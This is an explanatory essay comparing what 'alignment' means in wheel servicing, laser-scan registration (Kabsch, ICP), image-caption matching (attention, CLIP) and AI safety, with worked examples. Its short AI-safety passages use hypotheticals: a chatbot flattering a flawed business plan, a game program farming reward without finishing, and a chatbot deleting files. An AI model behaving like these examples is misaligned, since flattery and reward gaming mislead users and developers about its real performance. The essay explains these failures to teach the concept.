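# What "alignment" means in robotics, computer vision and language-model safety

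## What the word asserts, and the concepts the cases need

"Alignment" is a technical term with different meanings in several branches of computing. In robotics and mapping, it means laying one shape over another. In computer vision, the field that gets computers to interpret images, it can mean matching pictures with the words that describe them. In research on how neural networks and brains represent the world, it means how closely two such representations agree. In AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, it means getting a system to act as people intend or as their values require. Some of these kinds of alignment share mathematics, and a robot that follows spoken instructions may depend on all four, but a system can have one and lack another.

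The word "alignment" was already fashionable when AI safety researchers adopted it. In *Alignment*, a July 2025 post on the blog Language Log, the linguist Mark Liberman described it as an old word that has been gaining new meanings for decades. His quick search of research literature returned about 19,000 hits for 1970–1974 and 1.22 million for 2010–2014, after which the count fell slightly. Most of the rise came before the phrase "AI alignment" was in circulation. Search counts are rough, and his combine every sense of the word, so they can't show which field drove the rise.

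### A relation, and five questions about it

Alignment is a binary relation, as Jha, Svarc and Bagiński put it in *Position* (2026). To call one thing aligned is to say that it agrees with another, so a claim of alignment is incomplete until the speaker names both.

Speakers easily leave out what something is aligned with. In the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, a character's alignment is a label such as "lawful good", and players don't ask what the character is aligned *with*. A reader commenting on Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, recalling from memory, traced the label to an earlier wargame, Chainmail, in which a creature's alignment showed whether it would fight for the army of Law or the army of Chaos. If that is right, alignment was a relation in the first game and became a property in the second. The phrase "an aligned model" also leaves out what the model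 is aligned with, so the listener has to guess.

Two questions follow from the grammar alone: what is aligned, and to what? Three more help compare cases as different as a laser scan and a chatbot. These three are not from Jha and colleagues, and no field treats them as a standard list.

1. What is aligned?
2. To what?
3. Which changes to it may one make in order to bring it into line?
4. How does one measure the fit?
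5. What is the fit for?

The wheels of a car show how the answers go, and even there people quarrel about the first one. When a reader of Language Log remarked that alignment is something garages do to new tyres for an extra fee, another reader objected that garages align wheels and not tyres. The tyre maker Bridgestone has a third answer. In *What You Need to Know About Tire Alignment*, Bridgestone explains that the mechanic adjusts the suspension, the system that connects the vehicle to its wheels, and leaves the tyres and wheels themselves alone. Both corrections have a point. The wheels have to end up at the right angles, and the suspension is what the mechanic moves to get them there. (Neural networks have the same split: engineers change numbers inside the network because they want something different to come out of it.)

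Wheels are aligned when they match a specification, even if it calls for a slight tilt. For the coil-spring versions of the Model 3 and Model Y, Tesla's *Wheel Alignment* sets the camber of the front wheels, their tilt as seen from the front of the car, at −0.50 degrees, so the tops lean slightly inward. The tolerance is 0.45 degrees either way, which rules out a fully upright wheel. Each front wheel should also point 0.05 degrees outward, give or take 0.15, so a wheel that points straight ahead passes. The targets depend on the car's load. These figures apply with 68-kilogram ballast bags in the car to stand in for a driver and a front passenger, and without the bags the target for the front wheels is 0.06 degrees *inward*.

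Tesla's *Four Wheel Alignment Check and Adjust* describes the changes a mechanic is permitted to make. The mechanic loosens certain links in the suspension, shifts them toward or away from the car's centreline, and turns the tie rods that set the direction of the front wheels. These models have no dedicated adjustment point for camber, so the mechanic can correct it only as far as the slack in the suspension allows. The permitted changes do not include bending a wheel or editing the specification to match the car. Editing the specification is a real possibility in cases where the same people build the system and write the standard for it.

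To measure the fit, the mechanic mounts sensors on the wheels, prints a summary of the angles, compares it with the specification, and repeats any adjustment that is still out of range. The fit is meant to make the tyres wear evenly and the car run straight, but the printout records neither result. Tesla's procedure ends with a test drive, which comes closer to checking them. A different purpose can also change the target angles. A racing team may deliberately set the angles outside the carmaker's range to get a particular kind of handling, and for that team a car that matches the carmaker's specification is out of alignment.

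### Geometric, correspondence and value senses

In the geometric sense, alignment means finding the movement that brings one shape onto another. For example, a surveyor might scan a room with a laser from the doorway and then from the window. Each scan is a cloud of points with positions measured from where the scanner stood, so the same wall has different coordinates in the two files. Aligning the scans means finding the shift and the turn that make the two copies of the wall coincide. Engineers also call this registration.

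In the correspondence sense, aligning two sets means pairing their items. For example, given a thousand photographs and a thousand captions in no particular order, the task is to find which caption belongs to which photograph. A correct list of pairs fully solves the problem, and neither the photographs nor the captions have to change. Comparing how a network and a person represent the same objects is closely related, since it requires first knowing which item on one side corresponds to which item on the other.

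The value sense concerns conduct. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The word "propensity" separates alignment from capability. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan with a fatal error. A chatbot that can't find the error lacks capability, but on this definition it is misaligned if it could find the error and praises the plan anyway because praise pleases users.

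Bengio and colleagues deliberately leave open whose intentions and values are meant. They may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. These groups can disagree. The user with the bad business plan, for example, may have wanted the praise. People also dispute what needs aligning. Liberman's post quoted a call for papers from AAAI-26, a large AI conference, about ensuring that the "goals and actions" of AI systems are aligned with human values. One reader replied that the people who deploy the systems are the ones who need alignment.

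### An older social sense

Sociologists used the word in a similar way in the 1970s. Liberman, in his second Language Log post, quotes from "Aligning actions" (1976) by Randall Stokes and John Hewitt, who studied what people do when something in a social situation goes wrong. People apologise, offer excuses, explain their motives, or say in advance that they don't mean a remark the way it will sound. Stokes and Hewitt called these moves aligning actions and gave "alignment" two meanings. People align their individual acts with one another so that they can act jointly. They also maintain an alignment between conduct and culture when somebody has departed from what others consider normal or proper.

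Liberman thinks the second meaning is exactly the one in "AI alignment", though he adds "or so it seems to me". He does not claim that anyone borrowed it from the sociologists. He found no reference to them in a 2016 talk by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose title included the phrase, and he supposes that Yudkowsky took the word from ordinary educated English.

The two uses are close but not exactly the same. Both align conduct with people's expectations, but they differ in the changes they permit. The aligning actions that Stokes and Hewitt describe are largely verbal. An apology, for example, repairs the relation between an act and the norm it broke without changing the act. If a chatbot deletes someone's files and then apologises gracefully, the apology is an aligning action in the 1976 sense, but a developer who wants an aligned system wants the chatbot to leave the files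 alone.

### Training, loss, embeddings and reward

Most work on alignment in the value sense involves neural networks, as does much current work on the other senses. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights largely determine what the network produces for a given input. *Training* sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly based on examples, so nobody writes the finished weights by hand.

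To adjust the weights in the right direction, the training program needs a score for how badly the network is doing. A *loss function* is a formula that turns the network's output into one such number, where lower is better. In the simplest case, there is only one weight, *w*. Suppose a program predicts delivery times in minutes by multiplying the distance in kilometres by *w*, and *w* starts at 3. For a 2-kilometre delivery that actually took 10 minutes, it predicts 6. If the loss function is the squared error, the loss is (6 − 10)² = 16.

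The training program then calculates how the loss would change if *w* changed slightly. Here the slope is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, and the minus sign means that raising *w* lowers the loss. The program raises *w* by a small amount, say 0.05 times the size of the slope, which moves it from 3 to 3.8. The prediction becomes 7.6 minutes and the loss falls to 5.76. Training a large network repeats this step with billions of weights and enormous numbers of examples. The loss can measure almost anything a formula can express, such as the gap between a predicted word and the real one, or the distance between a photograph and its caption.

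The distance between a photograph and a sentence is measured between their embeddings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a network uses to represent an input. The numbers act as coordinates that place the input at a point in a space. Google's *Embeddings*, a teaching module on machine learning, uses food as its example. A crude way to represent the dishes on a menu is to give each dish a long list of numbers, with a 1 in that dish's own position and 0 everywhere else. This makes every dish equally far from every other, even though, as Google points out, a hot dog is more like a shawarma than like a salad.

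A trained network can do better with far fewer numbers. In Google's illustration, "hot dog" becomes the point (2.98, −0.75, 0). If shawarma were at (2.7, −0.5, 0.2) and salad at (−1.0, 1.5, 0.4), both invented points, the hot dog would be about 0.4 from the shawarma and about 4.6 from the salad by the ordinary distance formula (subtract coordinate by coordinate, square, add, take the root). During training, the program adjusts the weights so that similar examples land closer together, and the distance between two points comes to represent how similar the items are.

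Embeddings are hard to compare for two reasons. Their individual numbers rarely have a meaning that a person could name; there is usually no coordinate for "dessertness", for example. They are also usually specific to the task for which a network was trained, so the first coordinate in one network may have nothing to do with the first coordinate in another. Static embeddings, a simpler kind, have a further limitation: they give each word a single point whatever the sentence around it, so "alignment" would have the same location whether it referred to car wheels, laser scans or chatbots.

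A loss like the one in the delivery example requires a known right answer. Many tasks don't have one, but someone can still tell good results from bad. A *reward* is a number that scores how good the results are. In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives rewards, and learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. *Artificial Intelligence Terms and Concepts*, a University of Florida textbook, gives the example of a program that plays a video game with a computer mouse. Its actions are movements, clicks and turns of the scroll wheel, and its reward might be the points it scores. Nobody tells the program which click was correct. Training makes the actions that led to more points more likely, including actions that scored nothing at the time but led to points later.

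People choose the reward, as they choose the loss, and both measure fit, as the mechanic's printout does. A good score may not serve the purpose, however. If the designers of the game program wanted it to finish the game, but it finds a corner where it can collect the same points over and over, it will maximise its reward without ever finishing. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of failure as goal misspecification, in which the objective the developers wrote down is an imperfect proxy for the goal they had in mind.

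## Fitting two laser scans together

A robot with a laser scanner has to fit one scan to another every time it moves. If it rolls half a metre towards a wall 3 metres away, its next scan shows the wall at 2.5 metres. A program calculates the turn and shift that lay the second scan over the first. These show how the robot moved and let the program add the new points to a map. Roboticists call the combined task of building a map and tracking the robot's position in it *simultaneous localization and mapping*, or SLAM.

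In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe the task as finding the transformation that *best* aligns the two clouds. "Best" has to be defined by a formula, which is easiest to understand when we already know which points in the two clouds match.

### Known matches

Let p₁, p₂, … be points in the new scan (the source) and q₁, q₂, … the same physical spots in the old scan (the target). The program looks for a rotation R and a translation t that make this sum as small as possible:

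E(R, t) = Σ ‖R pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖²

In words: turn and shift each source point, measure how far it lands from its partner, square the distance, and add up the squares. *Self-Localization of Distributed Microphone Arrays Using One Source and Acoustic Reflections* (2026), which uses the method to work out where one set of microphones sits relative to another, calls this a Procrustes problem. (Procrustes, in Greek myth, stretched or cut his guests to fit his bed. The name suits this version badly, since a rotation and a shift can neither stretch nor cut.)

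The problem has an exact solution, usually named after Kabsch or after Kabsch and Umeyama. According to *A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm* (Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall, 2019), it requires little more than a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation. A two-dimensional example with three points can be done by hand. The source points (0,0), (2,0) and (0,1) correspond to (3,1), (3,3) and (2,1), in that order.

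**The program subtracts each scan's centroid, the average position of its points.** For any rotation, the best shift moves the rotated source centroid onto the target centroid, so the program can solve for the rotation first. The centroids here are (2/3, 1/3) for the source and (8/3, 5/3) for the target. After subtraction, the source points are (−2/3, −1/3), (4/3, −1/3) and (−2/3, 2/3), and the target points are (1/3, −2/3), (1/3, 4/3) and (−2/3, −2/3).

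For each pair, multiplying every coordinate of the source point by every coordinate of its partner gives a 2 × 2 matrix. Adding the three matrices gives H, which has the rows (2/3, 8/3) and (−2/3, −2/3).

The singular value decomposition writes H as a product UΣVᵀ, in which U and V only rotate or reflect and Σ only stretches. Here the two stretch factors are about 2.87 and 0.46. The best rotation is R = VUᵀ, which leaves out the stretching. Its rows are (0, −1) and (1, 0), so it sends any point (x, y) to (−y, x), a 90-degree counter-clockwise turn.

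In two dimensions, we can check this without the decomposition. Once the centroids coincide, the error for a turn of θ degrees depends on H only through (2/3 − 2/3) cos θ + (8/3 + 2/3) sin θ, and the error shrinks as that expression grows. The cosine term is zero, and the sine term is largest at 90 degrees. For this triangle, the total error is (20/3)(1 − sin θ), which is 6.67 with no turn and zero with a quarter turn.

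The translation is the target centroid minus the rotated source centroid: (8/3, 5/3) − (−1/3, 2/3) = (3, 1). As a check, rotating the source point (2, 0) gives (0, 2), and adding the translation gives (3, 3), the matching target point.

With clean data like these, every pair gives the same shift once R is known. With real measurements, the pairs give slightly different shifts, and the least-squares method finds the rotation and shift that best fit all of them. *3D Photography*, a set of course notes, credits this direct method to K. Arun and colleagues in 1987.

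VUᵀ can be a reflection instead of a rotation. Suppose the target were the source triangle flipped upside down, with corners at (0,0), (2,0) and (0,−1). The formula would return a reflection with zero error, but no robot can move in a way that turns a room into its mirror image. The best rotation is about 34 degrees and leaves an error of about 1.86. The program therefore computes the determinant of R, which is 1 for a rotation and −1 for a reflection. If it is −1, the program reverses the sign of the column of V that belongs to the smallest stretch factor and multiplies again. This accepts a larger error in exchange for a motion the robot could have made. *Fixing the Reflection Problem in SVD-Based Alignment* describes how two early versions of the method could return reflections when the data were badly corrupted, until Umeyama corrected the formula.

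The Kabsch algorithm extends to any number of dimensions, as *Optimal alignment of Lorentz orientation and generalization to matrix Lie groups* (2025) points out. Researchers can therefore also use it to rotate one network's embedding space onto another's.

### Unknown matches

Each laser scan contains thousands of unlabeled points, and the program has no list of which points in one scan match which points in the other. Singandhupe, Lokhande and La (2025), in *Registration of 3D Point Sets Using Exponential-based Similarity Matrix*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the program could find the matches from the right transformation, or the transformation from the right matches, but it starts with neither.

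The usual answer is to guess one, use it to improve the other, and repeat. The *iterative closest point* algorithm, ICP for short, works like this:

1. Start from a guess at the rotation and shift. With no better information, guess that nothing moved.
2. Apply the guess to every source point and pair each one with the target point closest to it.
3. Treat those pairs as correct and solve for the best rotation and shift, exactly as above.
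4. Compute the error. If it has hardly changed since the last round, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Comparing every source point with every target point would take too long for large scans, so programs store the target in a search tree, which lets them find close neighbours quickly. *Online Searching with an Autonomous Robot* describes a robot that used such trees and thinned out the points to match two 3D scans in about a second.

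Each round of ICP either lowers the error or leaves it unchanged, so the algorithm always settles. Besl and McKay (1992) state in *Method for registration of 3-D shapes* that it converges to the nearest local minimum of the mean squared distance. This is a position from which small changes make the fit worse, even though a much better fit may exist further away.

The triangle shows how this goes wrong. Suppose ICP gets the same six points without the pairing and starts with no rotation or shift. All three source points are closest to the target point (2,1). Every rotation fits equally well when three points share one match, so suppose ICP keeps the rotation at zero and only shifts the points. In the next round it again matches (0,0) and (0,1) to (2,1), but matches (2,0) to (3,1). The best fit to those pairs is a rotation of 14 degrees, with an error of 1.25. After that the matches no longer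 change, so the algorithm stops without ever having used the target point (3,3). The correct rotation is 76 degrees further and gives an error of zero. If ICP had started at 60 degrees with the correct shift, it would have found all three true matches in the first round.

An error of 1.25 on a triangle that size might make somebody suspicious, but the same kind of mistake can be harder to notice in a room. Suppose a robot in the middle of an empty room of 4.1 by 4.0 metres records only the four corners. It makes a quarter turn and records them again, but the program starts by assuming that it didn't turn. Every corner in one scan then lies about 7 centimetres from a corner in the other. The small shifts needed to match the four corners cancel out, so ICP stops at once, and the program reports an error of only 7 centimetres, although the heading is wrong by 90 degrees. If the starting guess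 had been wrong by a half turn, the reported error would have been exactly zero, because a rectangle looks the same after a half turn.

The first defence is to start from a good initial estimate. Gammelli and colleagues suggest taking it from odometry (an estimate of motion from the turning of the wheels), inertial sensors, or a coarse method that searches more widely. The second is to keep bad pairs from distorting the result. *Toward Zero-Shot Point Cloud Registration Across Diverse Scales, Scenes, and Sensor Setups* (2026) replaces the squared distance with a function that limits their influence. Singandhupe and colleagues multiply each pair by a weight that falls steeply with distance. With the scale of their formula set to 10 centimetres, a pair 10 centimetres apart gets a weight of 0.61, and a pair 50 centimetres apart gets about 0.000004.

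Giving distant pairs less weight is a sensible way to handle stray points. It is less clear that this helps when the initial alignment is poor, since the true partners may be the distant ones. Singandhupe and colleagues report good results with rotations drawn from the full range, but in those tests the source was a turned and shifted copy of the target, with outliers or noise added in some runs. Two scans of a real room overlap only partly, and many points in one have no partner in the other.

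Another family of methods searches the whole space of possible transformations. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in Global Solvers for 3D Vision*, describe branch-and-bound, which divides that space into regions and calculates a lower bound on the error in each one. If the bound is higher than an error the program has already achieved elsewhere, it discards the region. If the bounds are valid and the division is fine enough, the program ends with a certificate that no transformation has a lower error, to within a chosen tolerance. That rules out the failure with the triangle, but it doesn't help in the rectangular room, where two headings half a turn apart both give zero error. The search can also take a lot of computing time.

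### Recognising an object, finding north

A computer can also use alignment to identify objects. In 1990 Daniel Huttenlocher and Shimon Ullman published a method for recognising solid objects in a single photograph by laying a stored three-dimensional model over the image. The method picks three points on the model, pairs them with three candidate points in the image, and computes the pose (position and orientation) that would make them coincide. The calculation assumes the object is far enough from the camera that perspective can be ignored.

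Three pairs are enough to fix the pose up to a reflection, provided the three points don't lie on one line. The same three dots on a photograph could come from a triangle leaning toward the camera or from one leaning away by the same amount. Shoham and Ullman (1988) had explained in *Aligning a Model to an Image Using Minimal Information* that so few features suffice because the possible transformations are usually constrained, as they are for a rigid object, which can move in only a few ways.

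Because a suitable pose exists for *any* three such pairs, a wrong guess also fits its three points perfectly. A model with 10 corners and an image with 50 allow about 14 million ways of choosing three pairs, and nearly all are wrong. Huttenlocher and Ullman therefore tested each candidate pose on evidence that they hadn't used to compute it. Their program projected the model's entire outline into the image and compared it with the edges there. They tried it on partly hidden objects in cluttered scenes. Some methods for matching scans work similarly. They propose a transformation from four points, count how many of the other points land close to a point in the target, and keep the proposal with the highest count.

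Navigation engineers use "initial alignment" to mean finding which way an inertial navigation unit's axes point relative to the Earth, a task that involves no scans. The unit needs this information because it tracks a vehicle by adding up small measured motions from a known start. It contains accelerometers, which sense force, and gyroscopes, which sense rotation. In the simplest form of initial alignment, the vehicle stands still. The accelerometers measure the force holding the unit up against gravity, which shows which way is up. Sensitive gyroscopes measure the Earth's rotation, about 15 degrees an hour, and its axis shows which way is north.

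The unit measures two directions in its own frame, and the same two directions are known in the Earth's frame. Finding the rotation that carries one pair onto the other is the known-matches problem without the shift. In older units, motors turned a platform until it was level. A modern "strapdown" unit has no turning platform and stores the alignment as a set of numbers in memory.

This method can also fail. At the poles, "up" and the Earth's axis lie along the same line, so they don't determine a heading. A cheap gyroscope's errors can be much larger than the Earth's rotation rate of 15 degrees an hour, so a phone can't find north this way. And if an accelerometer is off by a thousandth of gravity, the computed horizon tilts by about 0.06 degrees, an error that can't be detected from the stationary readings.

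### Choosing the permitted transformation

The laser scan and navigation unit examples allow only movements that leave shapes unchanged, which is the wrong choice for some data. Maggio, Lim and Carlone (2025) encountered this problem in *VGGT-SLAM* when they built maps from ordinary video. They used VGGT, a neural network that estimates a 3D scene and the position of each camera from a set of images. On a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, VGGT can handle only about 60 images at a time, so their system cuts a video into batches, makes a partial map from each, and joins the partial maps.

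Neighbouring batches share one image, and each pixel of that image yields a point in both partial maps, which gives the system a dense set of matched pairs from the start. Maggio and colleagues first allowed rotation, shift and a change of scale, a total of seven adjustable numbers. This often worked, but in some scenes the maps did not fit together.

The cause was that VGGT-SLAM isn't given the properties of the camera's lens, such as its focal length. Without them, and without assumptions about the scene, images determine the scene's shape only up to a *projective transformation*, which keeps straight lines straight but can change angles and make parallel lines converge. VGGT usually resolves this ambiguity using what it learned in training about how scenes tend to look. When it doesn't, two partial maps of the same table can be warped in different ways, and turning and resizing them won't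 make them match.

In one tabletop scene with a single banana, the joined map contained two, which Maggio and colleagues call a "hallucination" caused by "misalignment". The two partial maps did not line up, so the same banana appeared in two places. In an outdoor scene, single bollards became clusters for the same reason. In work on language models, a hallucination is instead a made-up statement, and misalignment concerns goals or conduct.

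Allowing the full projective transformation brought the maps together. This transformation is a 4 × 4 matrix. Multiplying all 16 entries by the same number doesn't change the transformation, so it has 15 free parameters: three for rotation, three for shift, one for scale, five for the kind of stretching and shearing that a wrong lens estimate causes, and three for perspective. Five point pairs determine the matrix, because each supplies three equations. The system repeatedly fits the matrix to five pairs at a time so that a few bad depth estimates don't ruin the fit.

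More freedom did not always give better maps. Maggio and colleagues tested both versions with different batch sizes on TUM RGB-D, a standard collection of indoor videos with known camera paths. The numbers are the average error of the estimated camera path, in metres.

| New images per batch | Rotation, shift and scale | 15-parameter projective |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| 16 | 0.089 | 0.083 |
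| 32 | 0.074 | 0.053 |

The projective version had the lower error with the largest batches, the setting used in the main comparison, but the simpler transformation had the lowest error overall, with the smallest batches. On another collection, 7-Scenes, the two tied at 0.067 metres with the largest batches. The banana is good evidence that the simpler transformation's seven numbers are sometimes too few, but not that the projective version's fifteen are generally better.

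When the camera sees only a flat floor, many different projective transformations fit the points equally well, and the system failed to build a usable map from such a video. Maggio and Carlone (2026), in *VGGT-SLAM 2.0*, report that the transformation's 15 free numbers also let errors build up quickly, sometimes warping a scene beyond repair. The image that two partial maps share came from one camera at one moment, so their new version requires both maps to agree on that camera's position, direction and lens. It then estimates only a scale factor from the 3D points. On the TUM videos, the error in the estimated camera positions fell by about 23 percent.

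Changing the set of permitted transformations can also mean that the old method no longer works. *Optimal alignment of Lorentz orientation and generalization to matrix Lie groups* shows that the Kabsch algorithm can't be applied directly to the transformations of special relativity, which mix space with time. In *Learning Adaptive Solvers for Distributed Factor Graph Optimization on Matrix Lie Groups*, Shin, Ghaffari and Tian (2026) built one framework that accepts different sets of transformations. They used it with rigid motions to reconcile the paths of several robots, and with projective transformations to join maps from four robots over roughly 100 metres. They trained a separate model for each case.

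### What a low error leaves open

Registering two laser scans produces a transformation and an error in meaningful units, such as centimetres. Claims that a chatbot is "aligned" seldom come with either. The transformation consists of six numbers, three for the rotation and three for the shift, and an engineer can apply them to a point that wasn't used in the fit and see where it lands. A robot that reaches for what its camera sees needs the same kind of numbers to convert the camera's coordinates to the arm's.

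But ICP computes that error on pairs it selected for being close, so the error can be small even when the pairs are wrong. *Online Searching with an Autonomous Robot* explicitly assumes, in its description of ICP, that the pairs are correct in the last round. A certificate from branch-and-bound has the same gap, since it covers only the formula, which may give the wrong pairs a better score.

Alignment usually goes wrong where places look alike. To correct the errors that build up along a route, a mapping system tries to detect when the camera has returned to an earlier place, then joins the two parts of the map there. In an office, Maggio and Carlone found that the network proposing these matches had paired images of two different cubicles with high confidence. Accepting the match would have pulled two separate desks toward the same spot. They caught the mistake using a separate score, taken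 from inside VGGT, for whether two images overlap.

A long bare corridor is harder still, because each scan shows the same two walls as the one before. The best fit is therefore no movement at all, and, as *Experimental Implementation of an Invariant Extended Kalman Filter-based Scan Matching SLAM* (2014) explains, the estimated position stays where it is while the robot drives on. The error between the matched scans stays close to zero, so the robot needs a different sensor, such as a counter on its wheels, to detect the mistake.

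## Matching images with captions

In some fields, the matches themselves are the result, whereas a program that registers laser scans uses them only to calculate a movement. *Multimodal Referring Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods for outlining the object that a description refers to, defines multimodal alignment as establishing "meaningful correspondences between elements of different modalities", meaning different kinds of data, such as images, text or sound. The definition doesn't specify what an element is, and researchers have used "alignment" when the elements are words, regions of a photograph or whole photographs.

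This usage is well established. The survey *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment* (2025) covers only the fit between vision and language, though a safety researcher might expect a different subject from the title.

### From words to image regions

By the early 1990s, programs could pair the English sentences in the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament with their French translations just by comparing sentence lengths. In *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1993) then paired the words within those sentences. Their alignments show which English word each French word came from.

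One example pairs "And the program has been implemented" with "Le programme a été mis en application". The first four French words each come from one English word, the last three all come from "implemented", and "And" matches no French word. Six English words and seven French ones have 42 possible links. Each link can be present or absent, so there are about 4.4 trillion possible alignments.

Nobody had marked the right links, so the program needed the meanings of words to find the links and the links to learn the meanings. Scan matching has the same problem with the transformation, and the solution is again to alternate between estimating one and the other. Suppose the program has only two sentence pairs, "the cat" with "le chat" and "the dog" with "le chien", and begins by treating all links within a pair as equally likely. Since "the" occurs with "le" twice but with "chat" and "chien"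 only once each, the program estimates that "the" produces "le" with probability 0.5 and the other two with probability 0.25 each. "Cat" occurs once with "le" and once with "chat", so each gets 0.5. In the first pair, "chat" is now twice as likely to come from "cat" as from "the", so the probability of the correct link between "cat" and "chat" rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Another round raises it to 0.74.

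In the simplest of Brown and colleagues' five models, this procedure has only one maximum to find, so unlike ICP it can't get stuck on a worse answer after a bad start. But that model ignores word order, and they used it mainly to supply starting values for more realistic ones.

In 2014, neural translation systems typically compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers and wrote the translation from that, which worked badly for long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) kept a separate list for each position in the source sentence. Before writing each word, their system uses a small network to score how relevant each position is. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses the weighted average of the lists to choose the word.

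A soft alignment pairs each new word in a translation with all the source words, to different degrees. Bahdanau and colleagues used this term and described the mechanism as attention, and under that name it later became a standard part of language models. When their system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it put most of the weight for "zone" on "Area", two words further along. When it translated "the man" as "l'homme", it used both English words to produce "l'", because the form of the French article depends on the next word. A one-to-one link from "the" to "l'" would have lost that information.

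Soft alignment raised the system's BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75 on a test of 3,003 sentences. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. Training adjusted the alignment weights only to improve the translation and never compared them with a correct alignment. The evidence that the weights made linguistic sense came from looking at examples.

In *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, Karpathy and Li (2014) paired words with regions of an image. Their program finds 19 likely objects in each image, adds the whole image as a twentieth region, and gives every region and word an embedding in the same space. It then matches each word to the region with the highest score and adds up these scores to get one score for the image and sentence. Training pushes the score of a true pair above the scores of wrong pairs by a fixed margin.

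The training data paired whole images with whole sentences, without marking which part of a photograph "tabby cat" described. The program had to infer this from which matches produced the right total scores. When it matched each word separately, neighbouring words were assigned to regions scattered across the picture, so Karpathy and Li added a step that favours giving adjacent words the same region. Every word gets a region, even "is", whereas the translation program could leave "And" unmatched.

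The researchers first checked the inferred alignments between words and image regions by testing whether the program could find the right sentence for an image and the right image for a sentence. This test gives only indirect evidence about the alignments, because a program could choose the right sentence about a cat on a table while linking the word "cat" to the region showing the table.

### How CLIP learns the pairs

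CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, matches whole images with whole texts and doesn't look for links between their parts. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, first trained a network to write the caption of each image, but it learned slowly because many different captions can suit the same picture. They got much faster learning from the easier task of predicting only which text belonged to which image. They trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

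One step of this *contrastive* training works as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of pairs. CLIP's batches had 32,768.
2. One network, the image encoder, turns each image into an embedding, and a second, the text encoder, does the same for each caption. The program scales every embedding to length 1, which places them all on a sphere.
3. It computes the similarity between every image and every caption by multiplying their embeddings coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. A similarity of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. This gives a table with a row for each image and a column for each caption, over a billion entries in CLIP's case.
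4. It divides the similarities by a number called the temperature and converts each row into probabilities, so that every image has a probability for each caption. It does the same with the columns, which gives every caption a probability for each image.
5. The loss is low when the true partners have high probabilities. The program adjusts the weights of both encoders to lower it.

With two images and two captions, the table might look like this, with the true pairs on the diagonal:

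| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Image 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With a temperature of 0.5, the first image's two similarities become 1.8 and 0.2. To turn them into probabilities, the program raises *e* (about 2.718) to each power, which gives 6.05 and 1.22, and divides each result by their sum. The first image gets its own caption with probability 6.05 / 7.27, or about 0.83. The same calculation gives about 0.77 for the second image. Each caption gets its own image with probability 0.80 when the calculation runs down the columns.

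The loss for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. The loss averages 0.224 for the two images and 0.220 for the two captions, and CLIP's loss is the average of those, 0.222. Raising the similarities on the diagonal or lowering the other two would reduce CLIP's loss.

The temperature determines how much a small difference in similarity scores affects the probabilities. With two captions, if one scores 0.03 higher than the other, its probability is 0.51 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.01, the value CLIP reached in training.

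After training, CLIP can classify photographs with no further examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification. A user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a frog", and CLIP picks the caption most similar to the image. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, on the ImageNet collection without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples used to train ResNet-50.

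### Matched pairs that lie far apart

If we subtract 0.5 from every similarity in the example, the first row becomes 0.4 and −0.4, and the second becomes −0.3 and 0.3. The first image's similarity to its own caption is still 0.8 higher than to the other caption, and the second image's is still 0.6 higher, so the probabilities and the loss don't change. But the angle between the first image and its caption grows from about 26 degrees to 66, and the angle for the second pair grows from about 37 degrees to 73.

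CLIP's loss depends only on whether an image and its caption are closer to each other than to the alternatives, unlike the error in scan registration, which grows with the distance between matched points. CLIP can therefore match every image to the right caption even when no image is near its caption in the embedding space.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that CLIP places images and captions in completely separate regions of its space. They embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions and computed the average position of each group. The averages were 0.82 apart, on a sphere where no two points can be more than 2 apart. They called this separation the *modality gap* and also found it in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

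In their explanation, a network with random weights puts all its outputs into a narrow cone even before training, so the embeddings of unrelated inputs point in similar directions. In one untrained image network, the average similarity between two embeddings was 0.99. A second network with different random weights has a different cone, even if it receives the same data. The embeddings from CLIP's two encoders therefore start out apart, and training doesn't bring them together.

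Liang and colleagues trained two small CLIP models to separate the effect of the starting point from that of training. They left the first model's starting gap at 1.19. For the second, they used an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) to bring the captions as close as possible to their images, which reduced the starting gap to 0.04. The calculation is much like the Procrustes one for two scans with known matches. After training, the gap was 1.30 in the first model and 0.75 in the second. Training opened a gap even when there was almost none at the start, but the starting point still made a large difference.

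They also shifted the finished CLIP model's image and caption embeddings toward each other and found that its loss went up. Subtracting the same amount from every similarity can't raise the loss, but these shifts changed different similarities by different amounts. In a simulation with six pairs, closing the gap raised the loss only when two pairs were mismatched, with each image closer to the other image's caption. This effect gradually disappeared at higher temperatures.

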